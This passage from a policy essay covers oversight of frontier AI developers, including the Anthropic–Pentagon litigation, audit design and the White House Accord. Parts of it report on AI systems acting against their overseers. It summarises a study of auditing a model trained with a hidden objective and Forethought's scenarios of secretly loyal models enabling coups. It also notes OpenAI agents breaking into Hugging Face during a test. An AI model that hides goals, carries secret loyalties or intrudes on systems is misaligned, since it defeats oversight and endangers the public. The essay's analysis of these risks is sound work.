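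The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

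Both rulings can stand, because they interpret different statutes, but the judges gave incompatible accounts of why Hegseth acted. Lin's account of the events of 27 February is more convincing, because Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their own posts. The majority is right that a supplier need not be malicious to be unreliable. That justifies buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. It may also justify telling contractors not to build Claude into weapons, since cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from other firms' products. It does not justify Hegseth's attempt to cut off Anthropic's unrelated business.

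Lin's permanent injunction blocks one action, while the other remains in force. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) says that contractors that use Anthropic's models in federal work still face legal risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December.

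### What an arbitrary withdrawal costs

Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, including 50–100% of what it earned from defence contractors and related clients. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it in alarm. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin had suspended the restrictions in March, so later sales are weak evidence of what they would have done. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the government action it was reviewing, and called the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

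The harm probably extends to other companies, which now have reason to assume a higher *f* in the formula. They got another reason in June, when the Commerce Department restricted models that officials had reportedly approved. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

A company can also reduce its own *f* by doing whatever officials want, which may have little to do with safety. Anthropic had told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. A developer that fears losing its designation might withhold such a warning, and the government would then know less about the models it relied on.

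### Substitutes

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, but he still wanted to use Claude for up to six months after calling it a security risk. Civilian agencies moved faster and were less prepared. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order to stop using Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to work out how they depended on it and find alternatives. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, so Claude could be replaced for at least some work.

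Before a dispute with a designated company arises, a government needs to know which work could move to another company's model and how long the move would take. It could require important users to run a small part of their work continuously on a second company's model. These users would have to pay for two systems, but they would learn where the second one fails.

Having more holders makes removal easier but also reduces each one's charter value. Suppose holders divide $6 billion of yearly profit equally, with *r* at 10% and *f* at zero. Each holder's charter value is then $20 billion if there are three holders and $10 billion if there are six. If a breach is again worth $3 billion and has a 50% chance of being detected, the chance of withdrawal after detection must exceed 30% with three holders and 60% with six to deter it.

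But if the government removed one of three equal holders, the other two would each have to take on 50% more work. With six holders, the remaining five would each take on 20% more. Whether extra holders strengthen deterrence therefore depends on how much more willing they make the government to remove one. The cases of the rating agencies and the mortgage companies suggest that officials facing only two or three large firms may never act, in which case the higher charter value does not deter misconduct.

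### A transfer plan

Bank regulators have the most experience moving customers from one firm to another. In September 2008 they closed Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets, and sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase the same day. Its branches opened the next morning. The sale protected customers but made one of the country's largest banks larger, and a forced sale among AI developers could have the same drawback. Large American banks must now prepare plans for their own failure that identify which services would need to continue.

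A similar plan for an AI holder would record where every authorised copy of the weights is, who has the decryption keys and which customers could not tolerate an interruption. It would name an organisation that could run the models temporarily, much as the regulator took over Fannie and Freddie. The plan would also need contracts that let the temporary operator use the data centres and keep paying the staff. Because engineers can resign, having the weights may not be enough to keep a service running.

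The government would then have to sell the model to another holder, keep it running until customers had moved, or destroy it. A sale would make sense if the old holder was untrustworthy but the model was sound. If the model itself was dangerous, it would still be dangerous with a new holder. The old holder would have to delete its copies under supervision and would face criminal penalties for keeping one.

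A recall can take longer when a model is deployed on the customer's systems. Lin found that Anthropic could not shut down the versions of Claude on military systems, so the department had to remove them itself. This protected the department from a sudden cutoff, but it also meant Anthropic could not quickly recall a faulty model.

### Penalties short of removal

A regulator whose only penalty is removal will ignore many breaches, because removal would do more damage than the breach did. One alternative, which Google used with Entrust, is to stop the holder from taking on new business while its existing customers carry on. For an AI developer, that might mean no new models or no additional chips until it fixes the problem.

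The SEC was eventually willing to impose a partial penalty on a large rating agency. In 2015 it accused S&P of misleading investors about how it rated some commercial mortgage securities, and S&P agreed to stop rating new securities of that type for a year. Investors could rely on other agencies in the meantime.

A smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one if the government is certain to impose it after detecting a breach. In the invented example, a suspension that cost the firm four years of profit would be a loss of about $6.3 billion in present value. If suspension always followed detection, the expected loss would be 50% of that, or about $3.2 billion, which is enough to deter the $3 billion breach. A 20% chance of permanent removal produced an expected loss of only $2 billion.

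A one-year suspension would cost the firm about $1.8 billion, and a 50% chance of losing that much would not deter the breach. The government would have to add a large fine or raise the chance of detection.

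## Who checks the holder and the government that chose it

The threat of withdrawal works only if breaches are discovered and officials leave compliant firms alone. A government that relies on private holders therefore needs people who can check the firms and other people who can check the officials.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" would assess them separately. An independent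 board committee would receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixed any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It may have slightly more legal force than that suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. The FTC could therefore pursue a signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but a company could keep its promise by hiring a lenient one.

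Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company sets an alarm to sound only after a model has contacted a thousand outside computers, and the alarm sounds at a thousand, the auditor can pass the control.

The auditors may also start work before there are standards to audit against. According to CNA, the companies are to hire them by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method. The public could therefore get six audit verdicts that can't be compared.

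The signatories promised to meet regularly and agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The companies would face less antitrust risk if an agency wrote the standards after hearing from them.

The arrangement has a precedent in the safety commitments that seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing, according to PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). Three years later, the companies have agreed to hire auditors, but each still chooses its own.

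### Internal teams and boards

An internal safety team can see more than anyone else, because it can read the logs of an unreleased model and ask the engineers what they changed last week. But it works for the managers whose decisions it may need to criticise, and they set its budget.

Insiders exposed the false floors in Chicago's grain bins and the water in De Angelis's oil tanks, so it makes sense to protect employees who report problems to someone outside. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires confidential reporting channels and protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Accord's internal teams report to a board committee, which does little for an employee who thinks the board is part of the problem.

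A board committee has more formal power than a safety team but usually knows only what others tell it. Formal power can also be too weak to enforce a decision, as it was at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered him a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, so the directors may have been wrong, but a board that was right would have faced the same pressure from staff and investors.

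A controlling shareholder, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can also replace directors who displease him, including those on an independent committee.

### Audits required by state law

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

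The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments. That presumably bars the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Outsiders will therefore learn more than they would from an audit under the Accord, which does not appear to require publication.

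Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The law specifies what the framework must cover, including the risks of using models inside the company (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)), but the developer decides how strict it is. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a framework that the developer had just weakened. ARI regards this discretion as the main gap in current law. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Haykel and Kimball write that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

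Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the leading developers. A damaging published report would probably worry the leading developers more than the fine.

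California has concentrated on who may be an auditor. The 2025 version of the bill SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have collected reports of their misconduct. Crowell & Moring reports that in the autumn of 2026 California enacted laws, presumably based on these bills, that create a "validation process" for AI auditors. A public register would help developers and investors avoid unqualified auditors, but it would not change who pays the auditors.

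### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years.

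The researchers assigned about half the plants to the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, they chose auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of these auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid the more accurate auditors more.

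At the plants that chose their own auditors, 7% of audits put dust and soot emissions above the legal limit. When the engineers measured the same emissions, 59% were above it. Auditors often reported figures just under the limit, which would attract less attention than very low ones. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

The usual price helps explain this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements. The researchers paid an average of 45,000.

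Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement did not come merely from having better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

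Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. They found some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They cautioned that the result may not hold in other industries.

The findings nonetheless count against laws that rely on certifying auditors. Gujarat already certified its auditors, rechecked their qualifications every two years and barred any firm from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row. It could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. These rules, which resemble what California has been considering, did not stop auditors from inventing readings for the clients who paid them.

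AI developers could pay into a similar pool, and a regulator could assign auditors from an approved list. Repeating tests would be easier in one way than in Gujarat, because a second team can run the same test on exactly the same model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But there are only a few large developers, so the regulator should repeat a random sample of tests from every audit rather than repeat a few audits in full. If 10 of an audit's 50 results are false, repeating 10 tests at random has about a 92% chance of catching at least one false result.

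Repeating an audit works for results that two teams can measure in the same way, but it is harder to repeat a judgement about whether a company's security staff are competent. A regulator could test the auditor by planting a fault and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere did something like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. A law that guarantees an auditor's independence may therefore achieve little unless it also guarantees access.

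ARI believes no real market for private AI auditors exists yet, so it would start with government examiners. A regulator may struggle to find enough qualified firms to assign. Giving more auditors access to model weights would also increase the number of people who could steal them.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

ANI reported that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch training and internal tests as they happen, and so catch problems that an auditor who visits once a year might miss. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and someone who had access to the logs but no part in running the test might have noticed before OpenAI did.

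The value of these pledges depends on who chooses the evaluators and who can dismiss them. A company that can end the contract at any time can stop an inquiry it dislikes. Evaluators would also need permission to report their findings to a regulator without first asking the company.

Aviation shows the risk of letting a company pay the people who check it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised some Boeing employees to carry out certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee investigated the aircraft's certification. It obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the employees who responded perceived possible undue pressure. Delegating the work saved the FAA effort but left it relying on people whose employer wanted the aircraft certified quickly.

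Inspectors paid by the government can also become deferential to the firms they inspect. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept its own examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. One person he interviewed had seen this attitude develop within three weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to limit the problem by moving its resident inspectors to another power plant after at most seven years.

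Government inspectors can demand documents and impose penalties, and they are the only checkers on this list whom the company neither chooses nor pays directly. But they work for a government that may want the model for its own armed forces, and a company cannot be sure that what they learn will be used only for safety. Former officials have said that staff at the government's testing centre report informally to the White House. If so, the centre's inspectors need someone to check them too.

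### Making officials explain themselves

Published criteria make it harder for officials to favour or punish a company, because other people know the rules officials are supposed to follow. Where a criterion has to stay classified, Congress's intelligence committees, which already review secret programmes, could at least check that officials apply it consistently.

Written reasons matter because courts can hold an agency to them. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have generally judged an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision later with new ones. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a judge can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the agency cannot adequately explain.

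Export controls are the government's quickest power over AI developers and among the hardest to challenge in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. A company that wants to challenge an order like the June letter to Anthropic therefore has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Either is much harder to prove than that officials explained their decision badly.

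Companies have more protection when they apply for an ordinary export licence. If the Commerce Department intends to refuse, its rules require it to give the applicant its reasons and 20 days to respond.

In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, Judge Lin could infer retaliation partly from Trump's and Hegseth's public posts. An official who kept quiet about wanting to punish a developer would leave a court much less evidence. A duty to give reasons would still help, because the official would have to write down a pretext that the company could test against the facts.

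The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, now coordinates federal AI policy. It had formally adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. He may well treat the company fairly, but a rule that officials must step aside from cases involving a firm they have fought would remove doubt about his impartiality.

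### Congress and expiry dates

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress says any temporary power to restrict a dangerous model should come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to override the decision.

Congress's override would be weaker than it sounds. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so in practice opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a president who had restricted a competitor of his friends.

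An expiry date can reverse that burden. If a restriction lapses after 60 days unless Congress votes to extend it, the president has to persuade Congress to keep it. The effect depends heavily on who can renew the restriction. A president can renew a national emergency every year by his own notice, and presidents have kept the one concerning Iran in force since 1979. By contrast, extending the Second Bank's charter required a new law, and the charter expired.

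A short restriction, such as one lasting 60 days, could expire while the model is still dangerous. A divided Congress might fail to extend it even if most members supported it. Letting a judge extend it, as ARI proposes for emergency orders, would reduce that risk because a judge has to decide one way or the other.

Regular reports to Congress are a weaker check, but they help members notice patterns. A single exclusion from a partner list may have an innocent explanation. If a report showed that officials had approved nine in ten applicants from one industry and one in ten from another, members could ask officials to explain the difference.

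### Limits on giving public power to private bodies

Many AI proposals would have private firms test models or write standards, but American constitutional law limits how much authority Congress can delegate to them. In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers, with the agreement of unions representing most miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs.

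Congress then changed the law so that the producers' boards only proposed prices, and a federal commission could approve, change or reject them. The Court upheld that version in 1940.

The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FCC collects money from telephone companies to fund service in rural areas, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the programme needs, and its estimate takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. A lower court had objected that the FCC seemed never to have substantially changed the company's figures. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company only advised and the FCC kept the power to decide.

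So Congress can probably let private verifiers test AI models and recommend that the government block one, provided officials can overrule them. A law that made a private verifier's verdict final would be much harder to defend. The Accord raises no such problem while it is voluntary. But its signatories suggest that it may make sense to put its measures into law "over time". A law that bound every developer to whatever standards those six companies agreed on would look a lot like the coal law of 1935.

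The legal test concerns who has the final say and does not guarantee that officials use it well. A testing centre with a small budget might accept every recommendation from a private body because it could not afford to repeat the work. That would probably be constitutional after *Consumers' Research*, but the private body would in effect still be regulating the companies.

### When a private firm must respect constitutional rights

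The American Constitution mostly restrains governments. A government agency cannot refuse someone a service because of their political opinions, but a private company usually can, unless another law forbids it. Whether a trusted holder could do so therefore depends partly on whether it counts as part of the state.

In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, had to respect free speech as a government agency would. Congress had created it by special law to serve government objectives and had given the government permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Comsat would not have met that test, since the president appointed only three of its 15 directors. An AI project that Congress created and controlled would probably have to respect free speech as Amtrak does.

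A licence alone almost certainly would not make an ordinary company part of the state. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the US Supreme Court explained that licensing a company, hiring it or even giving it a monopoly is not enough. The company has to do something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done, or the government has to compel the company's action or act jointly with it.

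Suppose a campaign group asks a developer for early access to a model and the developer refuses because of the group's politics. The group would have no constitutional claim against the developer, but it could sue officials if they had told the developer to refuse. The Supreme Court unanimously held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But the group would have to prove that officials caused the refusal, and with an unpublished list it might never learn they were involved. Congress therefore has a good reason to write any duty of fair access into the law that creates the designation, as it did for Comsat's carriers.

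### A holder that helps itself to power

Auditors and judges assume that somebody will obey them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that very advanced AI could make that assumption false. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and coups often fail because too many refuse. If AI systems did most of these people's work, a small group could seize power without persuading so many of them.

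They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, sell it to the armed forces and activate it later. Or a few people with exclusive access to the best model could use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons far better than anyone trying to stop them.

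The third danger is the most relevant to trusted holders, because designation gives a few organisations access that others lack. A lead of a few months may not matter much now, but it could matter a lot more if the leading model were speeding up research on its successor, because the lead might then keep growing.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against this kind of misuse and build models that refuse to help with it. They also want outsiders to audit models for secret loyalties, developers to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. By this reasoning, a government that keeps a partner list should include Congress's auditors as well as executive agencies, so that the people checking the president have tools as good as his.

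Nobody can carry out such a coup with current models, because soldiers still fly the aircraft and guard the buildings, and several companies have models of similar strength. The warning is about systems that can replace most people in those jobs, and nobody knows when such systems will exist. But the safeguards would take years to build, and a government that had already replaced its soldiers would have little reason to accept them.

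Every organisation that receives a powerful model is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. Having more holders could ease Forethought's worry about concentrated power, but it could also raise the risk that someone uses a model to make biological weapons. Both worries are easier to address if several organisations can use a model through a monitored connection but only a few hold its weights.

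An appeals court has already complicated the proposal that models should refuse illegal orders. It treated the restrictions trained into Claude as manipulation, so a developer that trained a military model to refuse to help with a coup could also risk exclusion. A model that refused only unlawful orders would still meet the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", but it is hard to decide what is lawful in the middle of a crisis, when the president's lawyers have given their opinion and the courts have not yet ruled. Davidson and colleagues' safeguards would work much better against a blatant seizure of power than against a leader who stretched the law one step at a time.

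### Three arrangements compared

The table applies the tests for government to Trump's June 2026 order, the November 2026 chip rule and ARI's blueprint for a federal law. The chip rule does better on them than its legal critics might suggest, because it is part of an older licensing system that already has procedures.

| Test | Executive order of June 2026 | Chip rule of November 2026 | ARI's proposed law |
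|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No. The framework and the criteria for partners are secret | Partly. The threshold is public, but there is no clear standard for granting a data centre a licence | Yes. A regulator would set minimum standards in five areas of risk |
| Written reasons | None required. Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Yes, when Commerce intends to refuse a licence | Yes, in effect, because officials would have to justify a longer emergency order to a judge |
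| Judicial review | Weak. The order creates no right that a company can enforce | Weak. Export controls are exempt from ordinary review | Strong for emergency orders, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court |
| Reports to Congress | None announced. Senators have written to ask for details | An annual report on export controls as a whole | Congress would have to look at the law again before renewing it |
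| Expiry date | None. A president can revoke it at any time | None | Nine years for the whole law |
| Who checks the holder | Government testers, with the developer's consent | Suppliers question their customers, and Commerce investigates | Government examiners, with approved private firms doing some of the work later |
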